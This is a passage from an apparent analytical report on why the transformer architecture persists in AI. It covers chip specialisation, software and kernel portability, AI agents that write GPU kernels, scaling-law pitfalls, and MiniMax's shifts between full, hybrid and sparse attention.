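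Liu and colleagues propose changing the transformer instead. They replace softmax and layer normalisation with tiny neural networks, so that more of the computation consists of matrix products. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a transformer trained from scratch with both replacements classified 79.97 per cent of images correctly, against 80.33 per cent for the ordinary version. This difference is within the variation between runs. The test is small, but it suggests that some standard parts of the transformer can be replaced when they fit the hardware poorly.

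Etched went furthest towards building a chip only for transformers. In 2024 it announced Sohu, which could not run convolutional networks or older recurrent ones, and wrote that its chips would be "useless" if state-space layers or another new design replaced transformers. It argued that flexible chips devote too little of their silicon to arithmetic. By its count, the H100's matrix circuits contain 2.7 billion transistors, a little over 3 per cent of the chip's 80 billion. That figure exaggerates the possible saving, since the other transistors include those for memory and data connections that a transformer chip also needs.

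The company used the hardware lottery as part of its business case. It reasoned that to replace transformers, a rival architecture would have to run faster on GPUs than transformers did on Sohu. It expected such chips to mark "the point of no return".

Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, reports that Etched has since pivoted to chips that support a variety of architectures. By June 2026 its systems were running Mamba as well as the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, according to AI Magazine's *Etched Emerges From Stealth With Working Chip*. The advantages Etched now advertises in *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026) don't depend on attention. They are arithmetic circuits that run at less than half the usual voltage and a fast pool of memory shared between chips.

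Etched reported over a billion dollars in customer contracts for the broader design. The trading firm Jane Street installed the first rack in July 2026, though it also led the funding round that valued Etched at 21 billion dollars a month later. A chip that takes three years to reach its first customer, as this one did, has to run models that nobody has designed when work on the chip begins. This gives chip makers a strong commercial reason to keep some flexibility, which limits how far they will go in locking in one architecture.

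Taalas, a Toronto start-up, specialises even more narrowly by building a single model's weights into the chip. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Taalas's first test chip ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights at close to 17,000 tokens a second. Taalas said this was 73 times the speed of an H200, with a tenth of the power. The chip can run only the model built into it, so a new model needs a new chip. However, only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change, and Taalas says it can have a new design ready for manufacture in about two months.

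In August 2026 the chip maker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, and it plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs (AMD, 2026). Chips like Taalas's would tie their owners tightly to a particular model but perhaps less tightly to its architecture, because the owners have to replace the chips for every new model anyway. How much less tightly depends on whether a different architecture requires changes to only two layers of the chip, as new weights for the same architecture do.

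### Hardware that does not multiply matrices

A few companies are trying to move away from digital arithmetic. In June 2026, Unconventional AI, led by former Intel executive Naveen Rao, released Un-0, a family of image generators meant for chips made of oscillators, circuits that produce a regular pulse. Unconventional AI's *Un-0* describes a model that starts the oscillators at random points in their cycles, lets them influence one another, and decodes their final positions into a picture.

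The underlying mathematics is the Kuramoto model, a standard description of how coupled oscillators pull one another into step. In its usual form, the position θ_i of oscillator i in its cycle changes at the rate

ω_i + Σ_j K_ij sin(θ_j − θ_i)

where ω_i is its natural speed and K_ij is the strength with which oscillator j pulls on it. A physical network of oscillators would carry out this calculation simply by running, which is where the hoped-for energy saving comes from.

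No such chip exists yet. The six Un-0 models use between 1,024 and 16,384 simulated oscillators (Deutscher, 2026, *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*). According to The Next Web, the company's paper reports results comparable to those of leading image generators such as Stable Diffusion. However, the released models produce images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, so they do not show that the method works for large images or language.

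Even simulations of oscillator networks can use the established hardware. Since sin(θ_j − θ_i) equals sin θ_j cos θ_i − cos θ_j sin θ_i, the sum over all oscillators can be computed by multiplying a matrix of the K values by lists of sines and cosines. When many simulations run side by side, these multiplications become the large matrix products that GPUs perform best. Researchers can therefore study oscillator networks cheaply before anyone manufactures one. An idea that did not translate easily into matrix products would be much harder to test.

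Extropic, which makes chips from circuits that switch at random with adjustable probabilities, is adapting to the transformer for now because transformers account for so much of present demand. Its *Z1T* (2026) presents transformer-like models for the company's Z1 chip, where each random circuit connects to only 16 others. The models use 4-bit weights and give each output four incoming connections, and a conventional chip handles the operations that Z1 cannot. Extropic estimates an energy saving of more than a hundredfold over GPUs. The company still expects its hardware to lead to its own kinds of model eventually. This is the hardware lottery in reverse, since new hardware has to run the established models to find customers who might later try something else.

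### Dense linear algebra or the transformer

The chips most strongly favour large, regular matrix products (dense linear algebra), and the transformer is only one of the architectures that use them. Convolutional networks ran on GPUs before transformers did, and the redesigned Mamba-2 runs on them now. A developer who replaces some attention layers with Mamba-2 layers needs new kernels but can keep the data centre. Much of the money already spent on chips has therefore bought hardware that would be equally useful for a rival architecture.

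Transformers fit the chips better in some uses than in others. During training, and when reading a prompt, a transformer processes many tokens at once and can apply the same weights to all of them. When it generates text, each new token depends on the one before, so it can process only one token per user at each step. For a single user, this means multiplying a matrix by a single list, which has an intensity of about 1 (see the table). Serving many users together raises the intensity, because the chip can apply each weight it fetches to all their tokens.

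In an example from Etched, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reads a 2,048-token prompt from one user and writes one token for each of 127 others. This takes about 304 trillion operations. The chip reads 140 billion bytes of weights and 72 billion bytes of stored attention data about the users' earlier tokens, so the intensity is over 1,400 operations per byte. Without the prompt, the 127 new tokens need only about 18 trillion operations, but the chip still reads the same 212 billion bytes, so the intensity falls to about 84, less than half of what an H200 needs.

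The data stored for attention grows with the length of each user's text, while the summary in a recurrent layer stays the same size. For long documents, the limits of current chips therefore give developers a reason to replace some attention layers or make them sparse, even though the same chips are said to entrench full attention.

Abandoning matrix products altogether is much harder. On the blog Computer Architecture Today, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe a circular problem in which nobody uses a different kind of hardware because software doesn't support it, and developers don't add support because nobody uses it. Researchers instead translate their problems into matrix products to benefit from decades of engineering. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg warn that nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be translated well into matrix products.

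They also give the opposing case, that if everyone uses similar hardware, improvements accumulate and ideas compete on more equal terms. On this view, neural networks won because they improved reliably with more computation, and the concentration on matrix hardware followed from that success. The history of GPUs fits both accounts, since researchers found a chip that happened to suit neural networks and then kept buying it because the results kept improving.

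Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg favour making successful chips more programmable over starting again with exotic ones. Nvidia did this when it opened its graphics chips to scientific computing, before deep learning had created a market for them. The added programmability makes chips somewhat less efficient now, and customers who run only transformers have little reason to accept that. Etched's change of plan suggests that some customers, or at least some chip makers, value the flexibility.

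A rival to the transformer that had already become popular could also justify the expense of its own chip. Etched argued in 2024 that when developers spend 10 billion dollars running a model, a gain of 1 per cent, or 100 million dollars, is enough to pay for a custom chip costing 50 to 100 million. The same calculation would apply to any other design used that heavily, and the company said it would build a chip for a successor to the transformer if one appeared. The calculation does not cover the period before a design attracts billions of dollars in spending, when developers have to show its worth on chips made for something else.

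How well a more easily inspected design would run on current chips depends largely on the arithmetic it requires. An interpretable network made of large matrix products could run in today's data centres with few changes. A network that kept only a few scattered connections per unit, or followed a different branch of a decision tree for each input, would leave most of a GPU's arithmetic circuits idle. Its developers could accept the loss of speed or pay for a new chip. They could also regroup the connections into regular blocks, as DeepSeek did with attention, if the design stayed readable.

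## Software that favours the established designs

Capsule networks ran badly on GPUs partly because nobody had written suitable kernels for them. Kernels are one of the layers of software between a researcher's idea and a working product, and engineers have spent years tuning those layers for transformers. Anyone who introduces a new architecture has to repeat some of that work. This takes a lot of engineers' time, though AI agents have begun to reduce the amount needed.

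### From an idea to a running model

Researchers usually describe a model in a framework, a library of ready-made operations such as matrix products and sorting. The best known are PyTorch, which Meta started, and Google's TensorFlow and JAX. The framework also calculates how each weight affects the error, so researchers write only the calculation that produces the output. A compiler turns the operations into instructions for a particular chip, and routines called kernels carry out the most demanding operations. Distributed training code splits the work among thousands of chips. After training, a serving system such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang runs the model for many users at once.

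| Layer | Work for a new architecture on the same chips | Work for the same architecture on new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A short new model definition | Support for each operation on the new chip |
| Compiler | Often none, though unfamiliar patterns may run slowly | A translator into the new chip's instructions |
| Kernels | New ones for each new core operation | New or retuned versions of nearly all of them |
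| Distributed training code | Ways to split the new layers | Changes to how chips exchange data |
| Serving system | Ways to store and reuse what the model has read | New kernels and memory settings |

A researcher can write a new recurrent layer in a few lines of PyTorch and get correct results the same day, but the layer may be too slow to train. If the code handles 4,096 tokens one after another and the chip takes 5 microseconds to start each step, a single layer spends about 20 milliseconds just starting steps. A custom kernel could run all the steps after a single start, but few researchers know how to write a fast one.

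Supporting a new chip and supporting a new architecture are also jobs for different people. A chip maker has to support PyTorch's operations only once, and every architecture built from those operations benefits. The kernels and serving code for a new architecture are useful only to people who have adopted it, and at first nobody has.

### How well the software moves between chips

Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, made what they believe was the first measurement of how well machine learning software moves between types of chip. They listed every function in three frameworks, including 2,898 in PyTorch, and ranked them by how often they appeared in a large collection of public Python code. From each framework they took the 20 most used functions and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. Exclusions left 63 to 65 functions per framework. They ran the frameworks'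 own tests of these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a third-generation Google TPU.

| Framework and version | Functions failing partly or wholly on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch 1.12.0 | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow 2.11.0 | 22% | 29% |
| JAX 0.4.8 | 2% | 3% |

The most common reason for failure was that nobody had implemented the operation for that chip. All 43 PyTorch functions that the team could time on both chips were slower on the TPU, and 81.4 per cent were more than ten times slower. In JAX, which Google designed with TPUs in mind, 91.8 per cent of functions were faster on the TPU.

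A real model would probably slow down less than these tests did. The tests were small and quick, so fixed delays such as recompiling code took up much of the measured time. One sorting function took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long, but a convolution took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU.

Failure rates were about the same for common and rare functions. Of PyTorch's 20 most used functions, 46 per cent failed on the TPU, slightly more than in the whole sample. The study gives good evidence that frameworks tied their users to particular chips, but little evidence that they disadvantaged unusual operations, which would matter more for a new architecture.

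The versions tested are now several years old, and Google has since worked to close the gap. In 2025 PyTorch models still reached TPUs through a separate package, PyTorch/XLA. One of the main additions in version 2.7 of that package was a kernel for attention, so the established operation was among those that got special treatment. In October 2026 Google and Meta released TorchTPU, which *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) describes as a native PyTorch backend for TPUs. Google has tested training on up to 8,000 TPUs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). Qwen3-8B, a standard transformer, used up to 52 per cent of the chips' maximum arithmetic speed for its own calculations.

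That result shows that the most common use now works well, but not how many of PyTorch's less common functions do. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) notes that some models may still need design changes or custom kernels to get the most from TPUs. It also reports that Amazon has opened a public test of similar software for its Trainium chips. Custom kernels remain the hardest part to move. Google's slides, *TorchTPU* (2026), list CUDA, Triton and Helion as kernel languages for ordinary PyTorch, but only Pallas and Helion for TorchTPU. A researcher who has written a fast kernel for a new architecture in CUDA or Triton would have to rewrite it for TPUs.

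### The software lottery

Software also influences which ideas researchers try. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 natural language processing researchers between November 2022 and May 2023. Several described researchers choosing methods partly because existing tools make those methods easy, which the paper calls a "software lottery", by analogy with Hooker's hardware lottery. One said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do".

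The interviewees also described large benefits. One recalled spending about 90 per cent of their time reimplementing other people's papers before shared frameworks became common, and others said that new students now needed a few weeks to get started instead of six months. Gururaja and colleagues compare good tools to implicit funding, because they let a group take on projects that would otherwise be out of reach. A group whose idea does not fit the tools gets no such help, so its research takes more effort relative to other groups' work, even if it is no harder than before.

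Citations are similarly concentrated. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. But a paper can cite BERT without using it, and BERT may be popular simply because it worked well. The interviews cannot establish how many better ideas went untried, because they record what researchers, mostly at Western institutions, believe influenced them. Frameworks have not been locked in very firmly. Mentions of them in the archive rose and fell as researchers switched between them, although each new leader attracted a larger share than the last.

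### What a serving system needs from an architecture

A new architecture also has to work with the methods that make models cheap to run. *No Free Lunch*, an LMSYS post on the SGLang blog about the return to full attention by the Chinese developer MiniMax, lists three that cause difficulty for recurrent layers: prefix caching, speculative decoding and low-precision storage.

Prefix caching means a model doesn't have to reprocess earlier text. When a user adds a 200-token message to a 20,000-token conversation, the system reuses its stored attention data and processes only the new tokens. A rival architecture that needed a tenth of the computation per token but had no such cache would have to process all 20,200 tokens, which would take about ten times as much computation in total.

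Full attention makes caching simple because it stores separate data for every token. If two users' texts share their first 5,000 tokens, the system keeps the data for those tokens and discards the rest. A recurrent layer stores only a running summary, and the system cannot recover the summary at token 5,000 from the one at token 20,000. It has to save copies along the way and predict where users will resume.

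In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft has four tokens and the large model accepts each with probability 0.8, as long as it has accepted those before, the average number of tokens produced per pass is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

The 1 is there because the large model always supplies one token of its own. A transformer that rejects a draft token deletes the data stored from that token onward. A recurrent layer has already mixed the rejected tokens into its summary, so the system must restore an earlier copy of that summary. Without a way to do this, the new architecture would lose a speed-up of up to 3.4 times, before subtracting the time spent drafting.

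Low-precision storage saves memory by rounding numbers. If the format can hold only multiples of 0.01 and each token should add 0.004 to an entry in the summary, rounding removes every addition. After 100 tokens, the entry is still 0 when it should be 0.4. Rounding affects attention data less because the system rounds each token's values once and doesn't change them again.

Engineers can solve all three problems with extra memory or labour. The problems are partly intrinsic to recurrent layers and partly path-dependent, because engineers designed the serving systems around the kind of data that attention stores.

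### Portable languages and open serving systems

Some software reduces this work for every design. Triton, an open-source language, lets programmers write a kernel as operations on blocks of numbers and leaves many details of the chip to a compiler. Open serving systems also add support for new models quickly. SGLang supported MiniMax's M2 on the day of its release, though this was fairly easy because M2 uses full attention. According to LMSYS (2026), by July 2026 SGLang could run models from at least nine families, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, on TPUs.

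A model gets software support quickly only if somebody wants it. SGLang had more than 1,700 contributors by then, and they had good reason to help a well-known developer launch a product. A small group with an untested architecture would probably have to add the support itself.

### AI agents that write kernels

Agents could do some of that work. Hammond, Markosyan and colleagues at Meta built TritorX to write PyTorch operations for the company's own chip. *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025) reports that TritorX produced working versions of 481 of 568 operations (84.7 per cent), which passed more than 20,000 tests. A full run takes a few hours. TritorX also works on simulated chips, so software can be ready before the hardware exists. But the team aimed for correct code rather than fast code, and left out operations the chip could not support.

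Zang, Tao and colleagues (2026) also measured speed in *KernelGenBench*. They gave agents up to 30 minutes to write each of 210 kernels in Triton for an Nvidia A100. The most accurate agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, got 87 per cent right, and its correct kernels ran on average at 0.78 times the speed of the existing ones. It succeeded on 92 per cent of standard PyTorch operations but only 68 per cent of specialised operations from vLLM. Four combinations of agent and model all failed on 13 of the 50 vLLM operations, including paged attention, which manages stored attention data in blocks. A new architecture is likely to need more specialised kernels like these.

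On six hardware platforms, the same agent got between 83 and 96 per cent of the 110 standard operations right. On one of them, however, its kernels ran at only 0.18 times the speed of the existing code. Another agent, AutoKernel, got 87 per cent right on Nvidia's chip but 25 per cent on one from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Claude Code used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens on other platforms as on Nvidia's, and took 1.7 to 2 times as long. Even so, the entire study cost only about 20,000 dollars in model fees, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6.

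Other results show larger speed-ups. In *LLM4LLM* (2026), an agent wrote kernels for a standard set of tasks on an A100. All were correct, and 97 per cent were faster than PyTorch's ordinary mode, which runs operations one at a time. The average speed-up was 22-fold, but the geometric mean, which a few extreme cases distort less, was 2.7-fold. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), Shui, Ma and colleagues used agents to write five kernels for Nvidia's B200 and measured speed-ups of 1.12 to 29.68 times over the code a contest supplied. Kernels that agents wrote with expert guidance beat those they wrote alone. Earlier in the year, *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) found that agents struggled to use the special features of the newest chips.

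### AI-accelerated research and the cost of switching

Kernels are a small part of AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to study a whole developer. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that this main estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis.

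In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would be especially useful for judging what a change of architecture now requires.

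Research output grows more slowly than the amount of code. In a July note on Anthropic, METR (2026) considered researchers who had spent half their time coding and now produced eight times as much code. Under a standard economic formula, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, and by less if the new code is longer or less important than the old.

Experiments impose a similar limit. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so that the speed of progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each. Doubling or tripling that speed without more computation would require labour to become four to nine times more productive.

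The effect of agents on lock-in depends on how much of the switching cost is engineering. In the earlier example, a switch costing 400 million dollars pays for itself in about 5.4 years. If half the cost is engineering and agents make that part ten times cheaper, the total falls to 220 million and the payback time to about 2.6 years. If engineering is only a tenth of the cost, the total falls only to 364 million and the payback time to about 4.7 years, because trial runs still need as much computation.

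Cheaper engineering should therefore weaken this cause of lock-in, especially for small groups that cannot afford a team of kernel specialists. But developers can use the same agents to improve transformer kernels and serving code, so rival architectures may still not catch up. If agents remain better at familiar operations than at specialised ones, as they were in Zang and colleagues' tests, the transformer could even gain more from them than a new architecture would.

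## Training recipes and the cost of proving a new design at scale

Agents can now write many of a new architecture's kernels cheaply, but developers still have to learn how to train it and find out whether it is still better at full size. Both require experiments, and the largest experiments are the most informative. MiniMax, which abandoned a hybrid design in 2025 and adopted sparse attention in 2026, has described this process in unusual detail.

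### What a training recipe contains

A training recipe covers the choices other than architecture that determine what a network learns.

| Part of the recipe | What developers choose | Why a new architecture may need something different |
|---|---|---|
| Data mix | The shares of code, books and long documents, and their order | Layers that must learn to find distant tokens need long texts to practise on |
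| Optimiser settings | The step size η, how it changes, and how many examples each step uses | Steps that suit attention may make another kind of layer unstable |
| Numerical precision | A number format for each calculation | Rounding errors build up in a recurrent layer's summary |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, graders, and the software that generates answers | The programs that generate answers and adjust weights must agree closely on each token's probability |
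| Evaluations | Tests for choosing between versions | The new design may fail at something the old tests do not cover |

The technical report *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) shows how large a training run can be. MiniMax pretrained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens, with a higher proportion of code, mathematics and science than ordinary text contains. The last 9.3 trillion included higher-quality data and long documents, and MiniMax raised the maximum text length in stages from 8,000 to 192,000 tokens.

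A single new component can require several changes to the recipe. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a small index scores blocks of earlier tokens and attention reads only the highest-scoring blocks. A block is either selected or not, so gradient descent cannot use the prediction error to improve the scores. The team therefore trained the index to imitate the attention layer it serves. When this training signal also changed the rest of the network, the prediction error rose sharply within a few hundred steps at some settings, and scores on standard tests slowly fell at gentler settings. Limiting the signal to the index fixed both problems. The index also learned better if the model began training with full attention, because attention patterns change quickly at the start.

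These changes also affected one another. A small model performed best when the index added its own output to the layer. Once the team introduced the initial period of full attention, that output was no longer necessary. Testing the component under only one recipe would have given the wrong answer for the other.

The transformer's recipe contains many small discoveries of this kind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI progress beyond human level, attributes gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Suppose 20 such changes each cut the computation a transformer needs by 5 per cent, or 64 per cent together. If only ten of them also help a rival design, the rival will need about 1.7 times as much computation as the transformer, even if it would be just as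 good with an equally mature recipe.

### Why small tests mislead

Suppose a developer compares a transformer with a rival in a small pilot, and the rival's reducible error (the part that more computation can remove) is 5 per cent lower. The transformer would need 2.8 times the computation to match it. But the rival improves more slowly with scale: its exponent b in the scaling law is 0.045, and the transformer's is 0.050. If both designs then receive k times the pilot's computation, the rival's reducible error divided by the transformer's is

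0.95k^(−0.045)/k^(−0.050) = 0.95k^0.005

The lead disappears when this ratio reaches 1, which happens at k = (1/0.95)^200, or about 28,500.

| Computation, as a multiple of the pilot | Rival's reducible error compared with the transformer's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% lower |
| 100 | 2.8% lower |
| 10,000 | 0.5% lower |
| 28,500 | Equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1.8% higher |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of training a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If a full run costs $300 million, a pilot with 1/28,500 of its computation costs about $10,500. Many university groups could afford that pilot, but very few organisations could afford the full run that would show the new design's lead had disappeared.

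A series of pilots of different sizes would let the developer estimate the exponents, but the difference between them is hard to measure. When computation increases a hundredfold, the transformer's reducible error falls by 20.6 per cent and the rival's by 18.7 per cent. A badly chosen step size in one of the larger runs could easily produce a gap that big. Such a mistake is more likely with the unfamiliar design, since developers already know roughly which settings suit a transformer.

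Small tests can also miss a design that would do better at scale. A rival that starts 5 per cent behind the transformer but has an exponent of 0.055 overtakes it at about 17,300 times the pilot's computation. Most developers would have dropped the rival long before then. Training at that scale requires fast kernels, reliable distributed training code and a mature recipe, which developers have built mainly for transformers.

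Scaling laws can also miss differences between models, because they usually predict average error over all tokens. Two models with almost the same average can differ greatly on the few tokens that depend on a detail from 100,000 tokens earlier. MiniMax ran into a version of this problem.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax-Text-01 and its successor M1, both from 2025, were hybrids. They combined full attention with Lightning Attention, a type of recurrent layer. In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which has full attention in all 62 layers. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, gave the reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

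While MiniMax was developing Text-01, the hybrid did as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, or combining several facts to reach an answer. The team devised a substitute test for this weakness that took less compute, and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But they did not know whether the substitute would still track real performance in larger models, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses they had not found. Sun adds that MiniMax's data changes constantly, so an experiment on last month's mix might give the opposite result today.

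The software was also immature. In theory, recurrent layers need less computation than full attention once a text exceeds a few thousand tokens, but according to Sun, many such layers leave chips waiting for data even during training, and M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning. Serving systems lacked some of the features that make full attention efficient to run. In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, Scholak (2025) confirms this from experience building hybrid models and recalls spending an afternoon looking for compatible versions of the necessary software.

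MiniMax also tried hybrids with sliding-window attention, in which each token in some layers attends only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* compares such a hybrid with full attention. The last three rows below show test results after further training on example answers.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
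| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service for a telecoms company | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service for a shop | 62.3 | 67.5 |

A developer who had run only the first three tests would have concluded that the sliding windows did no harm. The fall from 90 to 72 appeared only when the text was four times as long. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and with scores near 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two independent results is √(2 × 0.25/500), or about 3.2 percentage points. The measured gap of 4.5 points is only 1.4 times the standard error. Testing both models on the same tasks reduces the noise somewhat, but reliably detecting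 a gap of 2 points could still take several thousand tasks. Each task may require an agent to work through a whole code repository, so evaluation itself becomes a large expense.

In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka reads the results as more nuanced than a simple win for full attention, and regards the serving problems as limits of current software, not of every efficient form of attention. MiniMax was right to prefer full attention on its merits if hybrids reason less well even with a mature recipe, but the decision is an example of path dependence if unfinished software and little-tested recipes were mainly what held hybrids back. MiniMax gives both kinds of reason without showing how much each contributed.

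### Why M3 could use sparse attention

MiniMax gave up full attention again with M3, released in June 2026. MiniMax says the model has about 428 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. According to *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attention designs, 57 of M3's 60 layers use sparse attention.

MiniMax made the change partly to handle longer texts. It wanted agents that could work on long tasks, so M3 accepts up to a million tokens, compared with M2's 192,000. Full attention would make about 27 times as many comparisons at a million tokens as at 192,000. MiniMax reports that at a million tokens, M3 uses a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token and generates text more than 15 times as fast.

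MiniMax had also found a method that fitted existing software better than recurrent layers did. M3 stores separate data for every token, as full attention does, but saves work by reading only part of it. Lai and colleagues write that they chose this approach partly to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. They still had to write new kernels, but vLLM supported M3 on the day of its release. That support included prefix caching and speculative decoding, two of the features whose absence had been a reason not to use recurrent layers.

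M3's attention can reach any part of the text, unlike a sliding window. For each token, the index selects by content 16 blocks of 128 tokens, or 2,048 in total. Lai and colleagues compared this method on a small model with a sliding window covering the same number of tokens. The sliding-window model had a higher prediction error on agent tasks throughout training.

The saving is smaller than the ratio of a million tokens to 2,048 suggests, because the index still has to score every earlier token. In the team's test model, processing a text of N tokens takes about 16,384N² operations per layer with full attention. With sparse attention, the index takes 512N² and the attention itself 67.1 million × N. When N is 1,048,576 (a million tokens, rounded to a power of two), the second term equals 64N², so the saving is

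16,384/(512 + 64) ≈ 28.4

The computation still grows with the square of the text's length, and the reduction is at most 32-fold. On Nvidia H800 chips, the test model processed prompts 14.2 times as fast as with full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

MiniMax also had a better test of quality by then. Lai and colleagues trained models of 109 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, one with full attention and one with sparse attention almost from the start. The two models had nearly identical prediction errors throughout training. A third model began with full attention and switched to sparse attention late in training. After extra training on long texts, it averaged 72.1 on a set of 128,000-token tasks, against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 against 46.5 on another set. Sliding windows had caused a much larger drop in performance at that length.

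In this comparison, the model trained with sparse attention from the start scored 68.4 on a test about images of web pages, while the full-attention model scored 55.6. Much of that gap is probably chance, because the two models had almost the same prediction error and reading fewer tokens is unlikely to make a model that much better at understanding web pages. Gaps of 2 or 3 points on other tests are therefore weak evidence for or against sparse attention. The results also may not hold for M3, which is about four times the size of the test models, since Text-01's weakness had appeared only at a larger scale. The most direct check would be to train a full-attention version of M3, but that would mean paying for a second training run.

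MiniMax replaced full attention in most layers within eight months of defending it, so the company was evidently not locked in to it. But the replacement kept the rest of the transformer and most of the software around it. M3's release does not show that recurrent layers have overcome the problems MiniMax reported in 2025.

### Converting trained transformers

Developers can sometimes avoid training a new design from scratch by taking a trained transformer, replacing some of its attention layers and keeping most of its weights. This recovers part of the earlier investment in training, which makes switching cheaper.

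In *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026), Lan, Zheng and colleagues convert transformers into hybrids in four steps. They first train a recurrent replacement for each attention layer to produce outputs similar to that layer's. Then they choose which layers keep full attention. Next, they train the hybrid to match the original model's token probabilities. Finally, they train it on long texts.

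The choice of layers is difficult because the layers depend on one another. A model with 28 layers that keeps full attention in seven of them can do so in 1,184,040 ways. Lan and colleagues avoid testing these one by one. They give each layer a dial, α, between 0 and 1, and mix the two versions of the layer:

output = α × (full attention) + (1 − α) × (recurrent layer)

Each layer's α starts at 1. Training adjusts all the α values together, with every other weight fixed, on texts containing hidden passkeys that the model must find. It penalises both high α values and departures from the original model's internal results, so α stays high only in layers whose replacement would disrupt the model. The layers with the highest values keep full attention.

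For a model of 1.7 billion weights, this selection used 20 million tokens and 2.1 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 2,561 GPU-hours for an earlier method, PostNAS. These figures exclude the other three steps. The converted model had recurrent layers in three quarters of its positions and read a 256,000-token prompt 2.8 times as fast as the original.

The loss of quality depended on the model's size and the task. Lan and colleagues tried three kinds of recurrent layer. In a model of 0.6 billion weights, the average score on three tests of recalling details from a text fell from 68.9 before conversion to between 60.1 and 62.1 afterwards. The larger model's average went from 67.9 to between 67.7 and 70.2, but this was because a large gain on one test offset a drop on another from 79.0 to between 71.6 and 74.1. Scores on common-sense reasoning barely changed at either size.

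These models are hundreds of times smaller than M3. Scholak noted in 2025 that NVIDIA had shown good results from a learned choice of layers in models of 2 and 4 billion weights, but nobody had published such a result at M2's size. The comparison between models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights suggests that larger models might tolerate conversion better, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

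MiniMax's own attempt at a much larger scale failed. The team took models already pretrained with full attention and continued training them with sliding-window attention for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. A trillion tokens is about 3.4 per cent of M2's pretraining. They varied the share and arrangement of sliding-window layers, but every version got worse at long texts. Sun explains that some attention heads learn early in pretraining to retrieve distant information, or to find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it, and that later training could hardly change this. MiniMax tried to identify these heads and keep full attention for them, but could not find them all.

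In Lai and colleagues' test, switching to sparse attention late in training worked much better. They trained the model on 2.6 trillion tokens with full attention, then on 400 billion more while introducing and using sparse attention. The second stage was about 15 per cent as long as the first, but it also continued the model's ordinary training, so the conversion took less extra compute than that figure suggests.

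The difference probably arose because the index could still select the distant tokens that the model had learned to use, whereas a sliding window excluded them. Lan and colleagues likewise kept full attention where the model relied on it most. Conversion therefore lowers the switching cost mainly for designs that can still do what the trained transformer's layers do. A design that also replaced the feed-forward layers, or that had no layers at all, could reuse the training data and graders but few of the weights.

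## Investment, researchers and the head start of the current approach

A developer that abandoned layered neural networks would lose most of the value of its trained weights, but training is only a small part of the industry's spending. Companies have also built data centres, ordered chips years ahead and hired people who know how to train transformers. In its April 2025 safety plan, Google DeepMind gives this head start as one of the main reasons to expect the current paradigm to last.

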